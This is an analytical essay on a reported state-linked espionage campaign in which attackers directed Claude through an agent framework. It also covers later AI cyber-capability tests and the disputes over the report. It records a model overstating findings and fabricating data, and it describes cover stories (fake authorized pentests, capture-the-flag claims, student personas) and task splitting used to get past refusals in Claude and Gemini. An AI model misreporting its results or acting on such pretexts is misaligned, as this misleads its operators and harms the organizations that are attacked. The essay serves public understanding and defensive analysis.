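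These files were mainly used to resume interrupted work. A new run of a model has no information about earlier runs unless the software provides it. If an operator stopped the work on Larkfield on Monday, a new run of Claude on Tuesday could get from the files a working database password and a note that it had not yet tried the file server. Anthropic says Claude kept track of operations across sessions spanning several days, so operators didn't have to reconstruct its progress by hand. The files also helped the framework plan the next stage, according to Anthropic's summary of the case.

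People also used the records, which let one operator take over from another and helped whoever was in charge decide what to do with a compromised network. The other teams that apparently took over the group's access would have needed similar information. At Larkfield, they would have needed to know about the hidden administrator account, which systems it opened and what the first team had already copied. The records contained such details, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the other teams received them.

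Claude wrote the files through Anthropic's service, so the attackers were also leaving the company an orderly account of their operation.

### Where people had to approve the next step

Anthropic estimates that each hacking campaign needed perhaps four to six critical human decisions. It names three main approval points: moving from reconnaissance to exploitation, using stolen credentials for lateral movement, and deciding what data to exfiltrate and keep. CyberScoop counted at least four steps in Anthropic's diagram of the attack where a person checks Claude's output or sends the model back to do more work.

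The approval for stolen credentials is the least clear. Anthropic's overview of the operation says people authorized the use of these credentials for lateral movement. Its account of phase 4 says people gave authorization before Claude started collecting credentials, then reviewed what it had collected and gave further approval only for access to "particularly sensitive systems". On the second account, Claude could log in to most of the network without asking again. Anthropic also says Claude tested passwords by itself. If so, people did not approve every use of the credentials, because testing a password means using it.

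Anthropic describes no approval point for persistence and no human decision about the backdoor account in the database example, even though such an account gives the group lasting control and the victim might discover it. The operators may have approved backdoors in general when they built the framework, or written them into Claude's instructions.

The operators' reviews seem to have been short. Klein told the Wall Street Journal, as The Verge reported, that people stepped in at a few "critical chokepoints" to tell Claude to continue or stop, to thank it, or to question a result: "Oh, that doesn't look right, Claude, are you sure?" If the shortest review times in the two timed examples go with the shortest work times, and the longest with the longest, the operator's review took about 3 to 6 percent as long as Claude's work. An operator with two minutes could read Claude's report but could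 hardly repeat its tests, so the decision depended heavily on whether the report was right. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that Claude's false results forced operators to spend more time checking, which the example times may not fully include.

Graham presented the approvals as a limitation of the attack, which he said still "fundamentally required a human operator" to progress. Anthropic's evidence is equally consistent with the attackers choosing to require them. A spy service has good reason to want a person to decide when to break into a foreign ministry, since a clumsy intrusion can expose the whole operation. The criminal GTG-50020 later ran attack agents without supervision, so stopping for approval is not technically necessary, at least with the tools available in 2026.

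Approvals tied the campaign to the operators' working day. Klein told CyberScoop that, according to usage logs, the group worked mostly from nine to six and not at weekends. Claude could work for hours without help, but the group appears to have made little use of this at night or at weekends.

### Ordinary tools and where the capability lay

Claude ran mostly open-source programs, including network scanners, password crackers, and tools for exploiting databases and examining compiled software. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the campaign produced no fundamentally new attack techniques.

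GTG-1002's strength lay in getting common tools to work together, which Anthropic stresses because it makes the campaign easier to copy. Attackers who want to copy a group that relies on secret malware or unknown software flaws have to steal or rediscover them. Anthropic concluded that attacks like GTG-1002's could spread quickly, and the public frameworks that criminals and activists were using by September 2026 support that conclusion.

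Claude's contribution was substantial even though the tools it used were ordinary. A scanner can report that a server may have a flaw, but in a conventional operation, skilled people still have to interpret the result, write code that exploits the flaw, decide where to use a stolen password and recognize which of a company's files matter. Anthropic says the campaign depended on recent developments in AI models, which had become better at coding and following complex instructions, could act in loops with little human input, and could use outside tools.

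GTG-1002's advantage can't have come from Claude Code alone, because 80 percent of the banned accounts studied by Guru and colleagues had also misused it.

An experiment from before the campaign suggests how much the software around a model can add. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic tested six language models on ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines. To succeed, a model had to get into a network, move between machines and steal data. Without special software, no model completed an attack on any network, and only one, Claude Sonnet 3.5, stole even one file. The researchers then gave the models a toolkit called Incalmo, which translates a model's general plan into exact commands. With Incalmo, models fully compromised five of the networks and partly compromised four others.

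The models were the same in both conditions, so the toolkit made the difference. But the networks had no active defences, their flaws were already known, and the researchers had built some of the toolkit with these scenarios in mind. Incalmo also did a different job from GTG-1002's framework. It turned plans into commands for models that did this badly. In the 2025 campaign, Claude wrote its own exploit code and seems to have needed the framework mainly to provide tools, store progress and sequence the work.

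Newer models need less of this help. *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities* (2026), a post by the security expert Bruce Schneier reprinted in Security Boulevard, quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could succeed on a minority of the networks without the custom toolkit. In a simulation of the 2017 breach of the credit bureau Equifax, the model stole all the personal records using only standard tools on Kali Linux. It immediately recognized the publicly known flaw it used to get in.

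GTG-1002's capability probably came from combining Claude with the framework. Nobody has published a test of the group's framework with a weaker model, or of Claude without the framework, so how much each contributed is unknown. Building such a framework did not require a state's resources, though. CyberScoop reports that researchers at New York University had built a similar one earlier in 2025, using a publicly available version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack. Most of the programming that Klein called the hardest part also had to be done only once. After that, starting on another organization took little more than entering its name, and the operators spent their time reviewing Claude's results.

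## How much of the work the model did by itself

Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work in the GTG-1002 campaign is described slightly differently across sources. The full report applies it to "tactical work", Anthropic's web summary applies it to "the campaign", and Bengio and colleagues apply it to the "effort" involved in an intrusion. Tactical work, the narrowest of these, covers jobs such as scanning machines, writing exploits and testing passwords. A campaign also includes choosing the victims, which people did with almost no help, and the effort could include earlier programming.

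### Where the figure comes from

Anthropic bases the figure on the campaign's tempo, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity, but it gives no formula. Still, requests at the peak arrived faster than anyone could type them, which shows that software was operating Claude for long stretches. The imbalance between the data Claude read and the text it wrote also suggests this.

But none of this explains why the figure is 80 to 90 percent. If Anthropic had counted requests, Claude's share would be above 99 percent, because there were thousands of automated requests and only a few human approvals. The company presumably counted something else or gave human contributions more weight. Another analyst with the same logs might have estimated 70 or 95 percent.

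The logs also leave out some human work. If an operator spends an hour reading Claude's report and arguing with a colleague about it before telling Claude to continue, the logs look much the same as if the operator had done nothing for that hour. Anthropic puts the human share at 10 to 20 percent of "total effort", but it seems to have calculated this by subtracting Claude's share from 100 percent rather than by measuring human work separately.

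The estimate also doesn't measure how successful Claude's work was. Most of the attempted intrusions failed, and nothing suggests that Anthropic left Claude's work on them out of the estimate.

### Time, decisions and programming

Anthropic's two timed examples allow a rough check of the human share of the work. The lowest possible share comes from pairing the operator's shortest review with Claude's longest run, and the highest comes from pairing the longest review with the shortest run.

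| Example | Claude's time | Operator's time | Lowest human share | Highest human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a flaw | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 2/(2+240) = 0.8% | 10/(10+60) = 14% |
| Extracting a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 5/(5+360) = 1.4% | 20/(20+120) = 14% |

Only the top of these ranges overlaps with Anthropic's 10 to 20 percent. If short reviews went with short runs and long reviews with long runs, which is more likely, the figure would be about 3 to 5 percent.

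The examples leave out choosing targets, persuading Claude to take part and reviewing the results of reconnaissance, which may explain the gap. Anthropic may also have given more weight to a minute of an expert's judgement than to a minute of scanning.

An hour of Claude's time isn't equivalent to an hour of a hacker's time. Anthropic says in its web summary that a human team would have needed "vast amounts of time" to do the same work. If Claude's four hours replaced forty hours of skilled labour, ten minutes of human review would be about 4 percent of the total measured in Claude's hours but 0.4 percent measured in human hours, even though the operator and Claude did the same work in both cases.

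Counting human decisions gives a different answer. Anthropic reported four to six critical decisions per campaign, which probably means per organization attacked, since operators started each campaign by entering a target. Thirty targets would then have required at most 120 to 180 decisions, and fewer in practice, because many attacks must have ended before the later approvals.

Claude made nearly all the decisions by number, such as which server to scan next or where to try a password. But people chose every victim and decided whether to break in, and those decisions outweigh any number of small technical choices. A percentage of decisions would mean little unless someone first settled how much weight to give trying a password compared with targeting a foreign ministry.

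The timed examples also leave out building the attack framework, which Anthropic's head of threat intelligence called the hardest part. If that work is counted, the same framework looks more autonomous the more targets it is used on. In an invented example, the framework took 160 hours to write, and each target then took six hours of Claude's time and one hour of an operator's. With 30 targets, Claude would account for 86 percent of the hours if the programming is left out and 49 percent if it is included. With 300 targets, its share including the programming would be 80 percent.

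I would therefore read "80 to 90 percent"

 as an investigator's judgement that Claude did most of the hands-on hacking. The evidence supports that judgement, but it doesn't support the precision of a percentage.

### Claude's false results

Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data", according to Anthropic. Claude listed passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as critical discoveries. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, because people had to check Claude's findings. Anthropic doesn't say how many were false.

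Some false results are much easier to catch than others. If Claude supplies a password for the Larkfield engineer, software can test it in seconds by trying to log in. If Claude labels a drawing as the secret pump design, someone has to know whether that drawing is already in Larkfield's sales catalogue. If Claude overlooks the real design, the operator has no false claim to check and may never find out.

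The operators would have had trouble carefully checking every result in the short reviews that Anthropic gives as examples. If they checked results at other times, people did more of the work than the examples suggest. If they mostly skipped the checking, Claude worked more independently, but the group was acting on reports that were partly wrong.

### What newer models can do alone

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could not reliably carry out long attacks because they ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had already done and failed to recover from simple errors. Nobody had yet reported a real attack that a general-purpose model ran from start to finish. Tests over the following ten months have made that assessment out of date.

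Many of these tests come from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that runs models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

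The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished the range The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. That version also finished a second range, which the earlier one had failed to complete, in three of ten. The institute estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks in the same collection on every attempt, and the institute estimates that each would take an expert at least eight hours.

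The institute's sixteen-minute figure is consistent with GTG-1002, in which Claude worked for hours. The institute limited how much text the models could process, which lowers their scores. GTG-1002's framework also split attacks into small tasks, and the group didn't need to succeed four times out of five, since it got into only a handful of its 30 or so targets.

The simulated networks in these tests had no active defenders, and the models started with access to them. The AI Security Institute has since built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way through. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved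 it 12 times out of 12, with a fastest run of 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated computing cost of $50.

The Zero Energy result also doesn't show what an ordinary customer could get the models to do, because the institute had switched off their cyber safeguards. Thesis9 adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of test networks released in June, agents running earlier models performed inconsistently from run to run, failed at long chains of steps after breaking in, and set off honeypots, which are decoy systems meant to expose intruders.

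None of these tests measures how often a model states something false, but they offer indirect evidence. A model that takes over a whole simulated network in run after run must either invent few passwords or notice when they fail. This suggests that the limit Anthropic described in 2025 has eased a great deal for gaining access. Telling secret documents from public ones may matter most to a spy service, but it is less clear whether models have become better at this, since taking over a network doesn't require it.

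Attackers have also begun to automate checks of the model's findings. According to Anthropic's September 2026 report, the criminal GTG-50020 ran a workflow that retested each finding for working access before adding it to a report. The activist GTG-50029 used sub-agents to vet findings from different AI models. These checks replace some of the work that GTG-1002's operators had to do, and they don't require a better model.

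Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) reports that a leading model carried out every stage of an attack by itself on a real network rather than in a simulation. Booz Allen, a consultancy that sells cyber services, argues that testing a model alone understates the risk because tools and scaffolding add so much to what it can do.

### Risk scores for 832 banned accounts

GTG-1002 was a single case, chosen for publication because it was remarkable. In a June 2026 study, Guru and colleagues examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 and that had enough detail to match to ATT&CK techniques. The sample isn't random, because it leaves out attackers who escaped notice and those who left too little to classify.

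Some 69 percent of the accounts used Claude to develop capabilities, mostly malware, against the 6.5 percent that used it for lateral movement.

The study gives each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding three signals: how threatening the attacker is, how much the model contributed to the harm requested, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply their terms, so a single zero makes the total zero. Guru and colleagues chose addition so that, for example, someone who has built working malware but hasn't used it yet would still get a meaningful score. The scores indicate how worrying a case is and don't predict whether an attack will succeed.

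GTG-1002's risk score of 100 probably has little to do with the number of techniques it used, which was 30 compared with a median of 16 per account. Across the study, the correlation between technique counts and risk scores was only 0.27, where 1 would be a perfect match. Guru and colleagues attribute the score to the group's use of an AI agent.

They may be right, but the score isn't independent evidence. It includes the model's contribution, so an attacker who hands more work to Claude will tend to score higher. GTG-1002 would also have scored high on the other two signals even if Claude had only given advice, because it is a state-sponsored group that broke into government targets.

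Guru and colleagues checked one part of the score for this kind of circularity. When they removed the attacker's technical skill from the score, the six highest-ranked accounts stayed in the same order. They do not describe repeating the check with the model's contribution removed, which would help here. A better test would compare groups that had similar backing and targets but gave their models different amounts of freedom, but there are probably too few known cases to do it.

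The share of accounts with medium or higher risk rose from 33 percent in the first half of the study year to 56 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. More capable versions of Claude could also explain some of it, since they contribute more to the same request. But the requests also changed. Developing malware and other capabilities became less common, while looking up accounts inside a network and automating data theft became more common. The median number of techniques stayed at 16.

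### Autonomy and harm

Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that autonomy and harm are "separate axes", and two thefts in the same report illustrate this. Both involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment, and both began with a company that supplies software to other businesses. In one, AI agents did nearly all the work, and the attackers took data belonging to about 200 of the supplier's customers. In the other, the attacker took data from thousands of customers after Claude helped them understand the supplier's systems and build tools for copying data in bulk.

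The number of victims is a crude measure of harm, and the second supplier may have had more customers. But this is much of Anthropic's point, since the harm from a theft depends on what the victim holds and who else it can expose, and a model's independence changes neither.

Anthropic argues that autonomy reduces the labour and skill each attack requires while leaving the possible gains about the same, so attackers can go after victims who weren't worth the trouble before. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen signs of this, reporting a "marked rise" since September in attacks using AI agents, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency said the tools lower attackers' costs even though none of the weaknesses they exploit are new. A spy service might well spend $50 on attacking one of Larkfield's small suppliers, even if it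 would never have assigned a skilled hacker to the job.

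## What outsiders could check, and the dispute over the November 2025 report

Almost everything the public knows about GTG-1002 comes from Anthropic. Its November 2025 report contains a simplified diagram of the attack framework, a description of the six phases, two examples with time ranges, a list of tool types and a few estimates, such as Claude's share of the work. Readers can check whether these details are consistent with one another but have nothing outside the report to compare them with.

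Anthropic names no victims and doesn't say how many break-ins make up the "handful" it counts as successful. Its report includes no prompts, replies from Claude, exploit code or indicators of compromise. The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that the report also names none of the open-source tools. Anthropic blames the Chinese state without giving its grounds. The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), a reprinted New York Times story, adds that Anthropic didn't disclose how it learned of the attack. Anthropic wrote only that the sustained activity eventually triggered detection.

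### Missing indicators

Security researchers complained most about the lack of indicators of compromise. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, wrote that "in terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report", according to CyberScoop. djnn, a pseudonymous offensive security specialist, listed what such reports usually contain: the attackers' web addresses, file signatures, the tools they used, a table of ATT&CK techniques and advice for defenders. Because the report had none of these, djnn thought it "smells like bullshit". mbgsec (2025), a security blog, also criticized the lack of code snippets and network captures, and complained that Anthropic had still given capable hackers a blueprint to copy.

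Suppose Larkfield, the invented pump company, suspected that it was one of the 30 targets. If the attackers' addresses were published, its staff could search for them in the company's server logs from September. A match would warn Larkfield, and if the company announced it, the public would have the first evidence from outside Anthropic. Without the addresses, Larkfield has to wait for Anthropic to contact it.

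Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told CyberScoop that the company had given indicators to technology firms, research labs and others with which it has information-sharing agreements, but didn't want to share them with the general public. That reasonably answers the charge that Anthropic left defenders with nothing, at least for defenders who have such an agreement. It does little to help readers check whether the account is true, because Anthropic doesn't name the recipients and CyberScoop quotes nobody who says they have seen the indicators.

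Publishing indicators might also have resolved less of the dispute than the critics implied. GTG-1002 mostly ran open-source tools, so the file signatures would also match tools used by many legitimate testers. Server addresses would have been more useful, but even a match in Larkfield's logs would show only that the attackers had been in its systems, not whether a person or a model had chosen each command.

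Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, asked to see prompts, code samples and failures, and to know how often people had to step in. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold prompts that got past its safeguards, because attackers could reuse them, but a count of Claude's false results wouldn't help them.

In 2026, Guru and colleagues at Anthropic filled one of the gaps on djnn's list by counting the campaign's ATT&CK techniques. They used the company's own records, so their study adds detail but does not independently confirm Anthropic's account.

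Other companies had been more open. The Stack notes that in October 2025 the security firm Volexity published indicators together with its finding that UTA0388, a group believed to have links to China, was using language models. Volexity inferred the use of AI from the campaign it observed, based on signs such as nonsensical decisions and the pace and variety of the attacks. Anthropic could see the AI being used directly but had to infer who was using it.

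### The attribution to China

Within days of publication, Klein gave CyberScoop some of the reasons for blaming China. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers. Its targets matched what the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency, would have wanted. The operators worked office hours, and at one point they seem to have stopped for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was more evidence that he couldn't disclose.

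Of these, the overlap in infrastructure is potentially the strongest. Security companies keep records of servers that known groups have used, and they could compare them with GTG-1002's if Anthropic published the addresses. The match with the ministry's goals is harder to assess without the victims' names, since many countries' spies would be interested in technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and governments. Office hours and holidays suggest where the hackers live but not whether the ministry employs them, since a private contractor in China would take the same holidays off.

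In its web summary, Anthropic stated its conclusion with "high confidence" but didn't define the term. *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language*, a guide by the security company Sophos based on a US intelligence community scale, applies the term to judgements that rest on consistent, high-quality reporting from multiple sources, with few gaps. If Anthropic used the same standard, it had evidence beyond its own logs. Klein's mention of overlaps with earlier groups fits this, but he didn't say where the comparison data came from.

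Several critics wondered why Chinese spies would use an American model. The Grugq, a pseudonymous security researcher, asked why they needed Anthropic if China was doing so well in AI. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that in the spies' position she would have built something in-house, because Anthropic was likely to notice them. She suggested that they wanted to be seen, to send the US government a message.

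The choice looks less strange given that Google and OpenAI also reported Chinese state-linked groups using their models in 2025, and that Russian spies used Claude in 2026. The hackers may have wanted the best tool available and expected not to be caught. Also, Anthropic can only catch spies who took this risk, because a group that followed Saade's advice and ran its own model would never appear in Anthropic's logs.

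The Chinese government rejected the accusation. On 14 November 2025, a Bloomberg reporter asked Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian about the campaign, mistakenly describing it as an attack on Anthropic. Lin said he wasn't familiar with the specifics, called such accusations groundless and without evidence, and said that China opposes hacking and fights it according to law (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025*, 2025). Liu Pengyu, a spokesperson for the Chinese Embassy, called the attribution "unfounded speculation" (Fox Business, *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*).

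China regularly denies such accusations, so its denial is little evidence either way. But Lin was right that the report offered no public evidence for the attribution, and Western critics made the same complaint. Fox Business noted at the time that no independent agency had confirmed the attribution.

### Corrections and changes of wording

The web summary originally said that Claude made "thousands of requests per second" at the peak of the attack. On 14 November, a day after publication, Anthropic corrected this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second" and recorded the change at the foot of the page. The full report gives the lower rate.

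The original figure for the peak request rate was too high by a factor of hundreds or more. The corrected rate is still too fast for a person typing, so it supports Anthropic's argument from speed. At three requests a second, 5,000 requests take less than half an hour.

Anthropic's wording on China's role has also varied. The full report, as first published, states without qualification that a "Chinese state-sponsored group" ran the operation, while the web summary from the same day presents this as an assessment. In a disclosure form for the congressional hearing that December, Graham (2025) called the campaign "CCP-sponsored", referring to the Chinese Communist Party. In September 2026, Anthropic called it a "suspected state-sponsored campaign".

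"Suspected" probably doesn't mean that Anthropic had become less sure about GTG-1002. Anthropic announced no change in its view, and the September report uses the same phrase for state-linked groups in general, including in an introduction that covers its Russian case. The original report's unqualified statement is the exception, because it left out the uncertainty that even a high-confidence attribution carries.

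### Ordinary tools and a low success rate

Beaumont also objected that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders already had ways to detect them. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of St. Gallen, said in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* that existing frameworks and scripts could be similarly efficient, and that chaining the phases of an attack without human validation was still difficult. She called the campaign a hybrid, with an AI coordinating the work under human direction.

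Anthropic agrees that the tools were ordinary and that people approved the main steps. The dispute is over whether it matters that a model coordinated the tools. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, told Live Science that the attacks themselves were trivial, but that it was frightening that the AI largely directed them. Klein estimated that the same work would have taken a team of about ten people without the AI, though he didn't explain how he reached that figure.

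A script can try a stolen password on every machine in a list, but it can find trade secrets in a database only if someone has specified in advance what they look like and where the company keeps them. Anthropic describes Claude exploring unfamiliar databases and sorting their contents by intelligence value, which an ordinary script can't do. If that description is accurate, Mitrokotsa's comparison with scripting fails for this part of the work. But Anthropic's example of a database extraction only lists the steps Claude took, and even one redacted transcript would have been a better response to her comparison.

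Dan Tentler, the founder of the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that the attackers could get so much from the model. He asked why attackers should get 90 percent of what they want from models that give everyone else flattery, obstruction and hallucinations, in remarks to Ars Technica that heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* repeats. The question was fair in November 2025, but it is less persuasive now that criminals have run attack agents without supervision and newer models have taken over whole simulated networks. Those results make Anthropic's account more plausible, though they can't show what Claude did in September 2025.

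The attackers' low success rate is more a reason to doubt that the campaign was effective than to doubt Anthropic's honesty. Seun Ajao, a lecturer in data science and AI at Manchester Metropolitan University, thought Anthropic had probably overstated how autonomous the attack was. But he listed the small number of successful break-ins among the details that "ring true", along with Claude's false results and the splitting of the attack into small tasks.

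If "a handful" means three to five, the group got into 10 to 17 percent of its targets. That rate is hard to judge without a comparable figure for human teams attacking similar organizations. A spy service might also consider breaking into one foreign ministry well worth 25 failed attempts, especially when each failure takes its staff only a few minutes.

### What Anthropic had to gain

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people with "dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. He wrote in a reply to US senator Chris Murphy that people who wanted "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour their own companies, were manipulating the senator. LeCun also had an interest in the matter, since Meta had built much of its AI strategy on models that anyone could download.

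Others saw the report as advertising. Daniel Card, a security professional, called it a "marketing stunt", and the researcher Bob Rudis said in PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* that the hype was good for business. Jones (2025), in *Spotting cybercrime is working for Anthropic’s marketing*, argued that the hackers' choice of Claude over Chinese models such as DeepSeek highlighted Anthropic's lead. The same choice made Saade and The Grugq suspicious.

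The Stack recalled an embarrassing 2024 post in which Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer, wrote that the company's Opus model could find complex software flaws with trivial prompting. Sean Heelan, a security researcher, examined Clinton's example and pointed out that the model appeared to have invented both the flaw and the fix. Clinton said he had written the post for a broad, non-expert audience.

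These are good reasons to discount words such as "unprecedented" and to ask for the data behind the percentages, but weaker reasons to think Anthropic invented the campaign. The company says it notified victims and the authorities, who would know if the intrusions hadn't happened. It also repeated the account to Congress, where a deliberate lie could be a crime.

Anthropic's critics also used the report in their arguments. In Fox Business, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, praised the company's openness but used the case to argue that Washington should rethink the race to deploy systems that "demonstrably empower adversaries".

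David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google, worried about the effect of such criticism when Anthropic published its September 2026 report. Martin quotes him as saying that the public knows about these attacks only because Anthropic investigated them, and that companies will stop sharing their findings if nobody rewards or requires it. His warning is plausible, but it is at least as good a reason to require disclosure as to soften the criticism. If disclosure were required, a regulator could see the evidence that a company won't publish.

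### Analysts who accepted the account

Many analysts accepted Anthropic's central claim that a Chinese state group had used Claude to run much of a real espionage campaign. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning* treated the campaign as the start of a new era in cyber warfare. Lee wrote in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, an article for the security training company SANS, that it "actually happened". The Strategist's *AI-enabled intrusions* (2025), from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, more carefully attributed the details to Anthropic. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) also took its description of the campaign from Anthropic's report when it invited the company to testify.

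Experienced people found the account credible, which is some evidence in its favor. But they were working from the same report as the critics, so their agreement doesn't add a second source. Some retellings also changed the facts. Lee wrote of about 30 American targets, although Graham had told Congress that the systems belonged to foreign governments and global companies. CyberScoop wrote in its opening sentence that the hackers had breached at least 30 organizations, but Anthropic reported only a handful of successes among roughly 30 targets.

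### The Russian case and Microsoft's findings

Anthropic's September 2026 report addresses some of the complaints about the November 2025 report. For GTG-20006, the Russian espionage group, it names the malware and publishes indicators of compromise. Martin reports that security experts largely applauded it, although it still gives no overall figures for misuse. He also contrasts its detail with OpenAI's reports, which The Stack had presented as the better example ten months earlier.

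Microsoft's reporting also supports part of the Russian case. Anthropic reports that the group compromised at least three firms that run hotel Wi-Fi and altered their DNS records, the directory entries that tell a device which server to contact. Guests who connected were sent to the group's servers, which tried to infect their phones and laptops. Microsoft had described this method in a July 2026 report, calling it CaptiveCrunch and linking it to Storm-2945, part of Midnight Blizzard.

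Two companies that saw the same operation from different vantage points therefore describe the same unusual attack and point to the same group. This is good evidence that Anthropic's investigators can recognize a real state-linked operation in their logs and describe it accurately, which makes their account of GTG-1002 somewhat more credible.

The increase should be modest. Anthropic's report came out two months after Microsoft's and calls its attribution "consistent with public reporting", so Anthropic's investigators may have relied partly on Microsoft to identify the group. In November 2025 they had no published account of the campaign to compare with their logs, so they had to connect an apparently new group to China themselves, which is harder than the task they are known to have done well.

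Microsoft's findings also cover only part of what Anthropic says about GTG-20006. According to Anthropic, the July report dealt with how the hackers stole data and delivered malware through the hotels. That doesn't establish how much of the work Claude did. Even if outside findings matched Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 to a similar extent, the 80 to 90 percent figure would still depend on Anthropic's logs.

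Only people with their own evidence could confirm that the 2025 campaign took place and that China was behind it. A victim could publish its server logs, or a company that received the private indicators could say whether they match a Chinese group it already tracks.

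## Presenting intrusion as authorized security testing

GTG-1002's operators got Claude to take part in the break-ins by claiming to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms running defensive tests. Anthropic says this role-play was the key to getting Claude's cooperation, and compares it to social engineering, which means tricking people into giving help or access. The group also gave Claude tasks that each looked harmless on its own.

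### The reported cover stories

Anthropic reported that GTG-2002, the criminal who stole data for ransom, claimed in an instruction file to be testing network security under official support contracts. An attacker who puts such a claim in a standing file only has to write it once.

Two state-linked groups gave Google's Gemini different cover stories when asking for help. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a China-linked actor who had already compromised a system and asked Gemini to find flaws in it. Gemini replied that a detailed answer would not be safe. The actor then claimed to be playing in a capture-the-flag competition, where people practise hacking on systems built for the purpose, and Gemini helped. The actor later used the same story to get help with phishing, exploiting software and writing web shells, which are programs that let an intruder control a web server.

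TEMP.Zagros, an Iranian state-sponsored group, also ran into refusals while researching custom malware. Its members posed as students working on a final university project or as people writing a paper on cybersecurity. Google is less clear about how much these stories helped.

The cover stories would take different evidence to disprove. Someone posing as a security firm's employee admits that the target is real but says its owner has agreed, so a model would need to know what the owner agreed to. A supposed competition player says there is no victim, so signs that the system belongs to a working business would be enough to disprove the story. The student's story is the hardest to disprove from inside a conversation, because it concerns what the user will do with the answer later.

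### Why permission is hard to judge

Neither the web server of Larkfield, the invented pump company, nor the work itself shows whether Larkfield has agreed to a test. In a post on the safeguards for its Fable 5 model, Anthropic says security professionals gain more privileges on a system, move laterally and develop exploits in valid tests. The company says the difference between legitimate and harmful work is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" It chose to have Fable 5 block such work until it can limit access to users it knows to be legitimate.

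Honest testers, like attackers, tell models that their work is authorized. *ATOBench* (2026), a benchmark for penetration-testing agents, has the agents treat the scope stated in the prompt as settled and not ask the user for clarification. That is reasonable for a benchmark, whose designers own the targets, but it means a model doing legitimate research may receive an unsupported statement of permission and an instruction not to question it. Google similarly says that the fake competition player's prompts would have been benign if a real player had sent them.

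One response is to ignore what users say about their intentions. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, argue that developers should base refusals on the technical content of a request. They had security experts rate requests on five properties:

- how much of an attack the answer would complete
- how much harm the attack could do
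- how much expertise the answer contains
- how much it would help a defender
- how often legitimate users ask for such a thing

The experts ignored the stated intent, with good reason. Linder and colleagues sent three leading models two requests for identical actions with different introductions, and all three models refused one and carried out the other.

Judging requests by their content would have made GTG-1002's cover story irrelevant. But it also makes a real contract irrelevant, so a strict policy turns away honest testers, and loosening it to accept them also lets in spies. Linder and colleagues acknowledge another limit in discussing GTG-1002: requests that each contribute little to an attack can together supply its decisive parts. They call their framework necessary but not sufficient.

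### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of something after new evidence, shows how little a claim of permission tells a model. Suppose that 1 in 200 sessions presented as security testing is hostile, and that 95 percent of honest users and 90 percent of hostile users say they have permission. All of these numbers are invented. The chance that a session is hostile, given that the user claims permission, is then:

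(0.005 × 0.90) / (0.005 × 0.90 + 0.995 × 0.95) = 0.0047, or 0.47 percent

Before the user claimed to be doing authorized security testing, the chance that they were hostile was 0.50 percent. The claim hardly changes that chance because hostile users make it almost as often as honest ones do.

Suppose the model's software can verify proof that the user controls the target, and that 60 percent of honest users and 1 percent of hostile users supply that proof. The table shows what would happen in 20,000 sessions.

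| What the model learns | Hostile sessions | Honest sessions | Chance that a session is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100 | 19,900 | 0.50% |
| The user claims permission | 90 | 18,905 | 0.47% |
| The user makes no claim | 10 | 995 | 1.0% |
| The user supplies verified proof | 1 | 11,940 | 0.008% |
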